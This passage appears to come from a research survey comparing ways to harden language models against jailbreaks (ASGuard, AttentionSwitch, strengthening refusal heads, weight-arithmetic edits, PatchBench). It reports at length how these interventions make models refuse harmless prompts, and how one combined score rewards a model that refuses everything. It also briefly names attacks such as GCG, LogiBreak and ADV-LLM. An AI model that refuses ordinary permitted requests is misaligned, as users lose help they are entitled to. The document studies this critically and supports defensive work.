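| OLMo-2-7B | 28 → 22 → 17 → 9 | 43.5 → 45.1 → 48.8 → 69.2 | 60.5 → 60.1 → 59.5 → 60.6 |

Ablation lowered attack success by only 4 to 13 points and raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard by at most 6. Scaling the same heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced attack success far more, but it more than doubled refusals on OR-Bench-Hard and lowered MMLU scores slightly more than ablation did.

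Damping toxic-text neurons worked better than zeroing them and did less damage. But learned scaling isn't necessarily a milder change, because the published formula doesn't restrict the factors to between 0 and 1. Training could have amplified some channels or reversed their sign.

Something like this probably happened in Gemma-2-9B, where scaling alone cut MMLU from 72.2 to 50.3. Zeroing the same nine heads lowered it by only 0.7 points, so most of the damage seems to come from what the rescaled heads wrote to the residual stream rather than from the loss of their normal output. Gemma's scaling factors were also trained more, and at a higher learning rate, than the other models'. The model also became less safe on ordinary harmful requests, with refusals falling from 96.7% to 91.9% on OR-Bench-Toxic, a companion set of requests that really are harmful.

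### What fine-tuning repaired

After the full method, MMLU was back to within 0.2 points of its original value in all four models. The researchers had removed the scaling that caused the loss, so this result shows that the fine-tuning did no measurable damage to MMLU, not that it repaired the loss.

Over-refusal did not fall with the full method. Llama-3.1-8B refused about as many OR-Bench-Hard prompts as with scaling alone, and the other three models refused 16 to 28 points more. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate ended at more than five times its original value. Park and colleagues trained a stronger version of the scaling for use during fine-tuning, so the two results are not strictly successive stages of one run. But the finished models contain no scaling, so their extra refusals must come from the fine-tuned weights. As the paper defines it, the loss for this step again covers only refusals.

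Some of these refusals may be reasonable. But if half of the prompts are harmful, as the ORFuzz volunteers' judgments suggest, and the finished Llama model refused all of those, its 66.8% refusal rate means that it also refused a third of the harmless ones.

The fine-tuned Llama model also resisted attacks it had not been trained on. Attack success fell from 15% to 1% for GCG, which appends an optimised string of characters, and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, which rewrites requests as formal logic. Park and colleagues interpret this as robust generalisation. But attack success would also fall if the model had simply become more likely to refuse anything suspicious, and the OR-Bench-Hard results suggest that it had.

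### Did other methods do worse?

"Minimizing" could also mean that ASGuard causes less over-refusal than the alternatives. Park and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on past-tense refusals and normal chat, mixed either 5/95 or 30/70. They also tested Circuit Breakers and Representation Bending, which train a model to shift its internal activations on harmful text. The table shows percentages for two of the four models.

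| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, OR-Bench-Hard refused | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Qwen2.5-7B, OR-Bench-Hard refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 28.9 | 51 | 12.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 5% refusals | 21 | 50.8 | 47 | 38.8 |
| Fine-tuning, 30% refusals | 3 | 80.3 | 0 | 98.5 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0 | 84.8 | 47 | 13.1 |
| Representation Bending | 11 | 77.9 | 30 | 12.2 |
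| ASGuard | 8 | 66.8 | 8 | 70.5 |

Among the methods that nearly eliminated the attack, ASGuard caused the least over-refusal on both models. Fine-tuning with 30% refusals made Qwen2.5-7B refuse almost everything on OR-Bench-Hard. On Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuning with just 5% refusals stopped the attack completely but lowered its MMLU score from 72.2 to 43.1.

Two other methods gave only a partial defence but did not increase refusals of harmless prompts. Representation Bending removed two-fifths of the successful attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, although the model also refused slightly fewer of the prompts in OR-Bench-Toxic. Circuit Breakers lowered the attack success rate on OLMo-2-7B from 28% to 20%.

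Fine-tuning doesn't always cause over-refusal. When separate Llama models were fine-tuned against GCG and LogiBreak, the 30/70 mix reduced refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to about 2%. But the models had become too permissive, and their refusals on OR-Bench-Toxic fell from 88.5% to 66.1% and 59.3%, respectively. ASGuard did not make the models too permissive, but it raised refusals on OR-Bench-Hard to 59.5% and 64.9%. It had selected only four heads for GCG and two for LogiBreak, so choosing fewer heads did not prevent over-refusal.

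### How the combined score weighs the costs

Park and colleagues summarise each method in a single number. Let T be the percentage of OR-Bench-Toxic prompts refused, H the percentage of OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused and M the MMLU score, with a subscript 0 for the original model. They compute

R = ⅓ [ (T − T₀)/(100 − T₀) + 1 − (H − H₀)/(100 − H₀) + 1 − |M − M₀|/M₀ ]

Overall = ½ [ (fall in attack success, in points) + 100R ]

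An unchanged model gets R = ⅔ and an overall score of 33.3. ASGuard scores 52.9 on Llama-3.1-8B, the highest of the methods in the main comparison.

The weights explain much of this result. For Llama-3.1-8B, each point of reduction in attack success adds 0.5 to the overall score. Each additional point of refusal on the harmful prompts in OR-Bench-Toxic adds 1.45, because the original model already refused 88.5% of them and the formula divides by the remaining 11.5%. Each additional point of refusal on the harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard subtracts only 0.23. A gain in refusing harmful prompts therefore offsets an increase about six times as large in refusing harmless ones. The component R, which is meant to measure robustness without the attack, rose from 66.7% to 71.8% even though the model refused more than twice as many harmless prompts.

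A model that refuses every request but keeps its MMLU score would have a T and H of 100 and an attack success of zero, so R would again be ⅔. It would tie with ASGuard at 58.8 on Qwen2.5-7B and outscore it on the other three models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where it would score 54.3.

Such a model is plausible. The Qwen model that refused 98.5% of OR-Bench-Hard after fine-tuning had an MMLU score of 74.1. Park and colleagues sensibly dismiss it as practically unusable, but their formula gives it an overall score of 58.7, only 0.1 points behind ASGuard. The separate figures are a better basis for choosing a method than the overall score.

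### Random heads

If ASGuard works because it found the right heads, treating other heads the same way should work less well. This was true of ablation, since silencing random heads lowered attack success by only 1 or 2 points. Park and colleagues also applied the other steps to ten heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were in none of the connections they had traced for either group. All figures are percentages.

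| Intervention on Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success | OR-Bench-Toxic refused | OR-Bench-Hard refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 | 88.5 | 28.9 | 68.2 |
| Scaling, random heads | 25 | 91.3 | 43.3 | 67.4 |
| Scaling, selected heads | 13 | 96.9 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Full method, random heads | 5 | 98.9 | 89.0 | 68.2 |
| Full method, selected heads | 8 | 96.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |

Scaling random heads reduced attack success by 17 points, compared with 29 for the selected heads. With over a thousand trainable factors, almost any set of heads may be able to push a model towards refusal. The random heads also caused much less over-refusal at this stage. For each point of reduction in attack success, over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard worsened by 0.8 points with random heads and 1.3 with the selected ones. The study tested only one scaling strength for each set, so this does not prove that random heads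 are the better choice. Scaling the selected heads less strongly might have worked better than either.

After fine-tuning, the order reversed. The random heads led to refusals on 89.0% of OR-Bench-Hard, 22 points more than the selected heads, and to a slightly lower attack success rate. This is the best evidence that the selection helps harmless requests, although it comes from a single random draw on one model. The combined scores, however, are almost equal, at 52.8 for the random heads and 52.9 for the selected ones.

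The reason for the difference is unclear. Perhaps, as intended, damping the vulnerable heads made training build better refusals elsewhere in the model. Or scaling the selected heads may already have made the model refuse most of the training prompts, so that fine-tuning changed the weights less. Random scaling produced fewer refusals, so fine-tuning would have changed the weights more. Repeating the fine-tuning on the same data without scaling would help separate these explanations. The ordinary fine-tuning baselines don't do this because they mix in normal chat.

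### A second team's results

In *AttentionSwitch*, Obidov, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran ASGuard on five models as a baseline for their own method. They trained the scaling and the weights at much lower learning rates than Park and colleagues did, so this is a gentler version of ASGuard. They also used different tests. The harmful prompts cover nine kinds of attack, the ordinary requests are 500 everyday instructions, and the over-refusal prompts are the safe questions from XSTest rather than the harder ones from OR-Bench-Hard. Each cell gives the percentage before and after ASGuard, with 120 training examples.

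| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Ordinary requests answered | XSTest refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.5 → 90.9 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 7.6 → 10.8 | 53.1 → 51.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.7 → 62.7 | 99.0 → 98.8 | 18.0 → 18.8 | 49.2 → 49.2 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 43.2 → 97.6 | 99.4 → 70.8 | 4.0 → 35.6 | 63.5 → 63.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 77.8 → 80.0 | 97.8 → 97.0 | 10.8 → 11.2 | 50.4 → 50.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.8 → 96.6 | 99.8 → 99.8 | 2.8 → 8.0 | 72.2 → 72.2 |

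On three of the models, ASGuard did little to stop attacks and had little effect on harmless requests. Gemma-3-27B had the best result, refusing 11 percentage points more of the attacks and 5 points more of the XSTest prompts while still answering ordinary requests. On OpenChat-3.5, the method blocked nearly all the attacks, but the model no longer gave a helpful answer to 29% of ordinary requests, which were everyday instructions with nothing suspicious in them. Its MMLU score rose slightly despite this damage.

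The same training recipe therefore affected models very differently. With 30 training examples instead of 120, OpenChat-3.5 still answered 93.6% of ordinary requests but refused only 75.1% of the attacks.

Obidov and colleagues designed AttentionSwitch, which scales each selected head's output by a single factor that can weaken or strengthen the head. The factor depends on the token and applies only while the model reads the prompt. Training pairs harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with the original model's answers, so it directly penalises changes to harmless answers. With 30 examples and a fifth of all heads selected, the five models refused an average of 96.6% of attacks, up from 71.2%. They answered 97.7% of ordinary requests, down from 99.1%, and refused 10.1% of XSTest prompts, up from 8.6%.

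In one variation on this design, they gave each channel its own factor, as ASGuard does, instead of using a single factor per head. The models refused about as many attacks but answered only 95.9% of ordinary requests and refused 12.7% of XSTest prompts. Separate factors can change the direction of a head's contribution as well as its size, producing vectors the head would never normally output. This helps to explain the side effects and may also be what went wrong in Gemma-2-9B.

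The choice of heads affected ordinary requests less than attacks. The models answered 97.5% of ordinary requests when the researchers combined ASGuard's selection procedure with their own scaling, and 97.4% when they scaled every head. The share of attacks refused fell to 94.7% and 92.3%, respectively. In this design, at least, careful selection mostly improves the defence. Training on harmless examples may explain why harmless answers stayed largely intact even when every head was scaled, but the study includes no version trained without them.

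### Correcting attention in an image generator

Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, use attention heads in image generators to suppress nudity. Their main test model, FLUX.1-dev, turns random noise into an image over 28 steps. They added a small set of extra weights that makes the model produce explicit images, then tried to undo the effect at runtime.

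Their method changes where a head attends, not the size of its output. An attention map records how strongly each part of the image draws on each word of the prompt and on other parts of the image. The researchers train a sparse logistic regression on labelled safe and unsafe examples. This gives each head a set of weights W, mostly zeros, marking the attention patterns typical of unsafe images. At each step, they multiply each head's current map by its W entry by entry and sum the results. They shift the maps of heads with high totals towards a safe reference map and leave the others nearly unchanged. The model then repeats the step with the corrected maps.

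This method, like AurA, selects by association rather than causal effect. Its correction depends on the image being generated, unlike a fixed scaling factor, and should be small for a harmless image.

On a set of prompts that tend to produce unsafe images, the correction reduced the share of images with detected nudity from 56.3% to 39.6%. To test harmless images, Azam and colleagues used captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, as prompts. They measured how well each image matched its caption with the CLIP score, a similarity rating from a separate model. The average score was 30.98 without the correction and 31.01 with it, so the images matched their captions as well as before.

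That is the study's only figure for harmless images, and it is not very sensitive. Five rival methods all scored between 30.89 and 31.03 on the same captions, including one that produced severe visual artefacts on unsafe prompts. Everyday photographs also rarely resemble the content that the method suppresses. A medical diagram or a classical statue would be a harder test, as the Python question is for a language model, but the study reports no results for such prompts.

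## What does it cost to strengthen the units that produce refusal?

Park and colleagues began with heads that help an attack succeed. A developer can instead strengthen the units that produce refusals, so that the model still refuses when an attacker disguises a harmful request. This risks over-refusal. A unit that pushes the model to refuse "How can I kill a person?" may also respond a little to the question about a Python process, and doubling the unit's output also doubles its push to refuse that harmless question.

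Chu and colleagues tested this approach on six chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, strengthening two kinds of attention head and one kind of neuron. *How to Make LLMs Safer?*, an earlier workshop paper by Chu, Sun and Weng, covered only the heads.

### Detection heads, refusal heads and safety neurons

A detection head attends to the harmful word in a prompt. To find such heads, the researchers used 51 pairs of prompts like the "bomb" and "model" pair. For each head they computed

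D = average of [A(harmful prompt) − A(neutral prompt)]

where A is the attention that the head pays, from the last token of the prompt, to the word that differs. A head that puts 30% of its attention on "bomb" but only 5% on "model" would score 0.25 on that pair.

A refusal head helps write the refusal. The researchers had the model answer both prompts and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer. At each layer, the refusal direction d is the average for the refusals minus the average for the helpful answers. A head's score is o·d, where o is the average vector the head adds to the stream while the model writes a refusal. Safety neurons are the feed-forward neurons that score highest on the same measure.

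These selectors use attention shifts and projection, not gradients, so a head can score highly for attending to "bomb" even if it doesn't affect the answer. The score for refusal heads and safety neurons uses only the refusals, so a head that writes just as much along d during helpful answers would score equally well. Strengthening that head would push the model towards refusing everything.

### Do the detection heads drive the refusal heads?

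Chu and colleagues propose that the detection heads recognise harm, the safety neurons reinforce that signal, and the refusal heads turn it into a refusal. When they zeroed detection heads or safety neurons at runtime, the refusal heads wrote less along the refusal direction, while zeroing random units had little effect.

That result could arise if many parts of the model depend on one another, so they also patched the detection heads' outputs between the two prompts of each pair. The refusal heads normally write more along d on the harmful prompt than on the neutral one, and the table shows how much of this gap the patch accounted for.

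| Model | Neutral output put into the harmful run | Harmful output put into the neutral run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.7% | 18.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.6% | 70.6% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31.1% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.3% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.5% | 59.8% |

In five models, the detection heads clearly influenced the refusal heads, but removing the harmful signal always had less effect than adding it. Redundancy would produce this pattern, since other heads that detect harm could still trigger the refusal heads after the patch.

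In Llama-3, the path carried almost nothing in one direction and little in the other. Yet doubling the detection heads' output made this model much more resistant to attack, so these heads probably affect its refusals by some other route. The proposed circuit therefore describes part of the process reasonably well in five models, but strengthening the units can also work in a model that the circuit doesn't describe well.

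### How much safer the models became

At runtime, the researchers doubled the outputs of the top 3% of detection heads and the top 3% of refusal heads, and multiplied those of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. In Llama-3, that is about 30 heads of each kind and 4,600 neurons. They tested the models on plain harmful requests and on two attacks: GCG, the optimised string of characters, and ADV-LLM, in which a language model learns to write such strings. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama Guard classified as safe.

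| Units strengthened at runtime | Six-model average, GCG | Six-model average, ADV-LLM | Llama-3, plain requests | Llama-3, GCG | Llama-3, ADV-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | 9.0 | 100 | 72 | 14 |
| Detection heads | 65.8 | 35.5 | 100 | 97 | 37 |
| Refusal heads | 64.0 | 28.7 | 100 | 92 | 54 |
| Safety neurons | 72.2 | 34.3 | 100 | 96 | 23 |
| Both kinds of head | 75.2 | 50.2 | 100 | 99 | 89 |
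| Heads and neurons | 85.5 | 56.2 | 91 | 97 | 27 |

On average, strengthening more kinds of unit improved safety more, but there were exceptions in Llama-3 and Qwen3. In Llama-3, strengthening the neurons as well as the heads lowered the safety rate from 100% to 91% on plain harmful requests and from 89% to 27% under ADV-LLM. In Qwen3, strengthening the detection heads alone gave a safety rate of 50% under ADV-LLM, but strengthening the refusal heads as well reduced it to 19%.

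The researchers then stored the best combination for each model in its weights and ran GCG again, optimising the strings against the edited models. The average safety rate rose from 43.2% before editing to 69.7% after. (One of the paper's tables gives a higher figure for Qwen3, which would make the average 70.7%.) The gain is smaller than at runtime because the attack was harder. The runtime experiment used strings optimised against the original models. For Mistral, the safety rate was 87% against the old strings and 62% against the new ones.

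### What the permanent edits cost

Chu and colleagues measured side effects only on the permanently edited models. They measured over-refusal on 1,000 prompts sampled from the full OR-Bench set, not from OR-Bench-Hard. Accuracy is the average over MMLU and three tests of common sense: HellaSwag, PIQA and WinoGrande. Cells with an arrow show the values before and after the edit.

| Model | Safe under new GCG strings, % | Borderline harmless prompts refused, % | Change in accuracy, points | WikiText perplexity |
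|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77 → 98 | 38.8 → 45.3 | −1.5 | 10.05 → 10.85 |
| Llama-2-7B | 53 → 87 | 69.4 → 64.2 | −2.8 | 11.62 → 18.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 → 62 | 31.6 → 48.3 | −2.0 | 9.90 → 10.90 |
| Guanaco-7B | 10 → 18 | 19.7 → 26.2 | −0.2 | 10.51 → 11.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 → 70 | 18.8 → 28.0 | −4.1 | 9.41 → 13.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 → 89 | 26.1 → 35.9 | −1.6 | 13.07 → 15.94 |

Refusals of borderline harmless prompts rose in five of the six models. The paper calls these changes marginal, but Mistral refused about 50% more of these prompts. The tradeoff was poor for Guanaco, where safety rose by 8 points and over-refusal by 6.5.

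Llama-2 refused fewer harmless prompts after the edit, which Chu and colleagues interpret as a sharper boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Its perplexity also rose by 58%, far more than any other model's. Since the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, refusals could have dropped partly because the model's writing got worse and no longer contained those phrases.

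Phrase counts can also overstate refusals. Elsewhere, the paper recognises refusals using a list of phrases that includes "However", "Instead" and "I understand", which also occur in ordinary helpful answers. If the researchers used the same list here, the absolute rates are too high, and the increases might partly reflect more hedging rather than more refusals.

The abstract reports an average accuracy loss of 1.7%, but the scores in the paper average out to a loss of 2.0 points. Some losses were larger. Qwen2.5's score fell from 79.2 to 71.6 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and from 74.9 to 69.5 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Guanaco's score on MMLU barely fell, but it could not have fallen far, since it was 34% and guessing gives 25%. None of the four tests requires the model to write out a multi-step answer, as GSM8K does.

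The researchers also measured how much the heads of three unedited models write along the refusal direction at the end of various prompts. In Qwen3, the refusal heads contributed 0.98 on harmful requests, 0.36 on borderline harmless ones, 0.26 on plainly neutral ones and −0.05 on maths problems. The differences were smaller in Llama-2, where the heads contributed 0.24 on harmful requests and about 0.15 on both borderline and neutral ones. These heads respond more to harm than to difficulty or unusual wording.

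If the edit doubled these values, a borderline prompt in Llama-2 would produce a stronger refusal signal than a harmful prompt did before the edit. In Qwen3, the signal from a borderline prompt would stay well below that of a harmful prompt before the edit. Based on these figures, Llama-2 should suffer more over-refusal than Qwen3, but Qwen3 suffered more. A head's direct output doesn't reliably predict the side effects of strengthening it, perhaps because later layers also respond to the change.

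### When stronger scaling makes a model less safe

The best strength differs between models. In a further test, Chu and colleagues kept the factor at 2.0 for both kinds of head and varied it for the top 1% of neurons. Before any change, the MMLU score was 66.6 for Llama-3 and 59.1 for Mistral.

| Factor for neurons | Llama-3, safe under GCG / ADV-LLM | Llama-3, MMLU | Mistral, safe under GCG / ADV-LLM | Mistral, MMLU |
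|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 99 / 89 | 63.3 | 84 / 48 | 55.0 |
| 1.5 | 98 / 27 | 63.1 | 93 / 68 | 55.8 |
| 2.0 | 72 / 33 | 55.5 | 97 / 81 | 55.3 |
| 2.5 | 9 / 5 | not reported | 98 / 96 | not reported |

Mistral became steadily safer with almost no further loss on MMLU, while Llama-3 lost nearly all its resistance. The first step on Llama-3 is the most worrying because safety under ADV-LLM fell by 62 points while MMLU and safety under GCG hardly changed. A developer who checked only those two measures would have missed the drop.

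Scaling the heads too strongly did similar damage. In Qwen3, raising the factor for detection heads from 2 to 3 reduced safety under GCG from 94% to 59% and its MMLU score from 70.3 to 43.5. With a factor of 4, only 2% of its responses were safe.

Strengthening refusal units can unexpectedly produce answers that Llama Guard rates unsafe. One explanation is that the units write so much to the residual stream that later layers can no longer interpret it, and the model loses its ability to refuse along with its other abilities. Another is that Llama Guard mislabels incoherent text. A human annotator judged 100 responses from the original and edited models under GCG attack, counting incoherent or irrelevant text as safe. The annotator rated 94% of the edited models' responses safe, compared with Llama Guard's 78%. For the original models, the ratings were much closer, at 68% and 63%. Such mislabelling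 would make an over-strengthened model look dangerous when it is actually useless, and a developer would have to read the responses to tell the difference.

### Damping what opposes refusal

A developer can instead weaken the units that push against refusal. Chu and colleagues keep only the units with the highest positive scores, so their rankings leave out those that oppose refusal. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) used gradients to look for both kinds of unit.

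They studied Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and several Indian languages that often refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in another language, such as Tamil. It is a mixture-of-experts model. In every layer except the first, the feed-forward block is divided into 128 smaller networks called experts. The model sends each token through only six of these, plus a shared expert that processes every token.

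The study scored whole attention and mixture-of-experts blocks, which are much larger than single heads or neurons. A block's score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the refusal logit. In the last layer, the mixture-of-experts block promoted refusal, with a score of +9.5, and the attention block suppressed it almost as strongly, with a score of −8.9. All other layers scored near zero.

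A projection method, which counts only what each block writes directly, gave less clear results. In Sarvam-30B it also found both blocks, but other large terms partly cancelled theirs. In a second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it showed almost no contribution from attention, whereas the gradient gave one attention block a score of −10.2, against +10.2 for the writer. The attention block is seven layers before the writer, so it probably acts by changing what later layers do.

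The researchers then multiplied the output of each block in Sarvam-30B by a fixed factor. Recovery is the share of harmful requests that the model used to answer and now cleanly refuses. The original perplexity was about 15.

| Change in the last layer | Recovery | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Attention block × 0.5 | 0.54 | 1.09 |
| Attention block × 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.92 |
| Mixture-of-experts block × 2 | 0.50 | 2.16 |
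| Shared expert × 3 | 0.00 | 23.7 |
| Restricted edit of eight heads | 0.03 | 1.01 |
| Ablation of four heads | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Halving the opposing attention block had few side effects and turned more than half of the harmful answers into refusals. Doubling the writer more than doubled perplexity. Its recovery rate comes from only six prompts, and the recoveries were degraded answers rather than clean refusals. Tripling the shared expert destroyed the model's fluency.

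These results support damping over amplifying in this model, but doubling a block changes its output by twice as much as halving it does. Cutting the attention block to a quarter, a larger change than halving, raised perplexity almost as much as doubling the writer did. The fair comparison for halving would be to multiply the writer by 1.5, which the published results don't include.

The attribution scores did not predict which change would work best. If effects were linear, multiplying a block's output by α would change the refusal logit by (α − 1) times its score:

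halving the opposer: (0.5 − 1) × (−8.9) ≈ +4.5

quartering the opposer: (0.25 − 1) × (−8.9) ≈ +6.7

doubling the writer: (2 − 1) × 9.5 = +9.5

Halving the opposer should therefore have been the weakest of the three interventions, yet it had the highest recovery rate and the smallest side effects. The scores identified the two blocks and the direction each one pushes, but the right strength had to be found by experiment.

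Changing only the highest-scoring heads had no effect on refusals or fluency. The opposition may be spread over so many heads that changing a few makes no difference. But this test was weaker than the others because most responses hit the length limit before the model had refused or answered.

Evidence on harmless requests is limited. With the opposer halved, the model refused 1 of 35 harmless prompts. If the true refusal rate were 10%, a sample of 35 would still contain at most one refusal about an eighth of the time.

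Kompella and Mahajan also strengthened the model's recognition of harm, but they used steering where Chu and colleagues used detection heads. They computed a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts and added it at layer 10. Adding it once raised the probability of a refusal in the next few layers, but the effect disappeared by the output. When they added it for every token of the response, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests that it had previously answered and 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of the same length, it refused only about 13% of those harmful requests. They did not measure perplexity for this intervention, so its effect on fluency is unknown.

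In Qwen3-30B-A3B, damping the opposer left perplexity unchanged, while amplifying the writer raised it by 20%. However, the paper gives no recovery rate for damping in that model, so perplexity may have stayed the same because damping had little effect. Amplification raised refusals by at most 24 percentage points, to 59%, and the model stopped working at factors above 3.

### Storing a trained change in selected weights

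Multiplying a unit's output by a fixed factor can only make that output larger or smaller. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) instead trains a new change, limits it to a selected part of the model and stores it permanently.

The selection method uses EAP-IG, which scores connections using gradients. For a harmful prompt, it compares a run that continues with a refusal opening and a run that continues with a compliant one. It then keeps the 15–20% of feed-forward output channels that account for most of the difference, which hold less than 5% of the model's weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 feed-forward output channels per layer, each an output of the whole block rather than an individual neuron.

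Next, they fine-tune two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, and allow only the selected weights to change. The edited weights are

θ′ = θ₀ + α(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

where θ₀ is the original model, θ⁺ the refusing copy, θ⁻ the complying copy and α the strength. The subtraction removes anything that both copies learned, such as the general style of the prompts.

The main table below shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with a separate edit for each category. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

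| Edit to Llama-3.1-8B | Crime | Hate | Health | Legal | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 / 42.2 | 1.4 / 61.8 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 1.2 / 4.4 | 1.2 / 8.4 |
| All output channels, no selection | 15.4 / 86.0 | 0.8 / 79.6 | 13.8 / 49.2 | 7.6 / 46.8 | 3.8 / 63.6 |
| Lowest-ranked channels | 1.2 / 65.0 | 1.0 / 74.6 | 0.8 / 19.0 | 1.6 / 18.8 | 1.8 / 46.2 |
| Selected channels | 2.6 / 83.6 | 1.0 / 83.6 | 10.8 / 51.4 | 6.2 / 42.6 | 7.2 / 63.8 |

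Selecting channels prevented most of the over-refusal for crime, but for sexual content it nearly doubled refusals of harmless prompts with no gain on harmful ones. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute the advantage for crime to the selection alone. But the version without selection also used a different form of fine-tuning, with 25 passes over the data instead of 8, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

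The edits to the lowest-ranked channels are a better control, because the training was otherwise identical. On Llama-3.1-8B, editing the selected channels raised refusals of harmful prompts by an average of about 20 points more than editing the lowest-ranked ones. On Gemma-3-4B, the average advantage was under 4 points.

The results for Gemma-3-4B also show how much other design choices matter. The cells again give harmless and then harmful refusals.

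| Edit to Gemma-3-4B | Crime | Health | Sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 / 34.8 | 0.4 / 4.6 | 0.4 / 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals only | 57.0 / 99.8 | 83.4 / 99.4 | 68.6 / 99.6 |
| Subtraction, whole network, α = 1.0 | 2.2 / 83.6 | 4.2 / 47.2 | 3.6 / 83.0 |
| Subtraction, whole network, α = 1.5 | 7.8 / 96.0 | 40.2 / 89.0 | 32.2 / 99.0 |
| Subtraction, selected channels | 2.8 / 90.8 | 9.6 / 52.2 | 3.2 / 74.2 |

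Fine-tuning on refusals alone made the model refuse most harmless prompts. Subtracting the complying copy avoided most of this damage, even when the edit covered the whole network. At a strength of 1.0, this unrestricted edit did about as well as the restricted one, but it was more sensitive to changes in strength. Raising the strength to 1.5 increased refusals of harmless health prompts from 4% to 40%. Kasliwal and colleagues compare their method with the unrestricted edit at 1.5, which makes the restriction look more valuable than it does at 1.0. The restriction's clearest benefit on this model may be that it makes the edit easier to tune.

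The runtime alternative, which adds a refusal direction to the residual stream, caused more refusals of harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 25% of harmless prompts and 85% of harmful crime prompts, while Gemma-3-4B refused 68% and 90%. The difference comes from the kind of change rather than where it is stored.

Across six models and five categories, the paper reports that models refused 0.6% to 12.8% of harmless prompts after the edit, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% before it, although its main table includes one case of 15.8%. The researchers chose α partly to keep this rate low. The harmless prompts are also ordinary instructions, such as "Write three adjectives that describe a day", that don't resemble harmful requests. Testing on them would not show whether the model now refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. Eswar and colleagues' edits to the same Llama model passed a similarly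 easy test but failed on OR-Bench-Hard.

Some of the prompts labeled harmful are mild too. The health category includes "Write three words on feeling unwell today", and the legal category asks for terms that define a court verdict. Refusing these counts as a success because the researchers treat health and legal advice as restricted topics, though most users would call it over-refusal.

The edits also increased refusals outside the categories they targeted. After the crime edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of a set of mostly sexual requests from SORRY-Bench, up from 67.5%, and all of a set of mostly legal questions, up from 65%. Kasliwal and colleagues point out that the channels selected for different categories overlap heavily. They count the transfer as a benefit, but it is a side effect for a developer who wants to block help with crime and still allow legal questions.

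The edits largely preserved knowledge and arithmetic. On Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU changed by at most 1 point and GSM8K fell by at most 1.2, far less than when Eswar and colleagues zeroed weight rows in the same model. Instruction following declined more. Llama's score on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a required format or length, fell from 73.9 to 68.9 after the health and legal edits and to 65.4 after the sexual-content edit. Gemma-3-4B lost less than a point on IFEval.

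## Which side effects do common tests miss?

Kasliwal and colleagues' edits to Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed its MMLU score, but one of them lowered its instruction-following score by more than eight points. A broad benchmark is even less likely to show damage that affects only a few kinds of request. If an intervention against "How can I kill a person?" also makes the model refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, exam questions about law or chemistry won't reveal it.

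### Testing requests close to the target

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test for this kind of local damage. They started from harmful requests that models answer, since a request the model already refuses needs no repair. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, removed duplicates and vague or malformed items, and ran the remaining 15,314 on eight open models. WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful content and refusals, flagged 6,380 of the 122,512 responses as unsafe answers. A language model then ranked each model's unsafe answers by comparing them in pairs. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, which gave 400 verified failures. About three-quarters concern weapons or cyberattacks.

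For each failure, another language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen are harmful: ten paraphrases, two translations and seven versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the original request's structure but ask for something innocent, and five reuse its harmful words in an innocent question. For the question about killing a person, "How can I congratulate a person?" shares the structure, "Which diseases kill the most people?" shares the word "kill", and the Python question shares both.

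The test produces two scores. The correction score is the share of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that the model refuses, and the preservation score is the share of the ten harmless neighbours that it does not refuse. A model that refuses 18 of the harmful prompts and three of the harmless ones scores 90% for correction and 70% for preservation, while a model that refuses everything scores 100% and 0%.

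Like XSTest, the preservation score covers only over-refusal. A wrong answer still counts as preserved, and so does a paragraph of nonsense.

### Good exam scores, spoiled neighbours

Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on four of the models. They call the methods "activation patching", but all four add vectors to the residual stream and don't copy activations between runs. AST adds the same refusal vector for every prompt. CAST adds the vector only when a prompt looks harmful, AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each prompt, and AlphaSteer computes a vector that should be close to zero on harmless prompts.

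Each cell gives the correction score, the preservation score and the change in MMLU, in percentage points. The first row gives the unmodified model's MMLU score instead of a change.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
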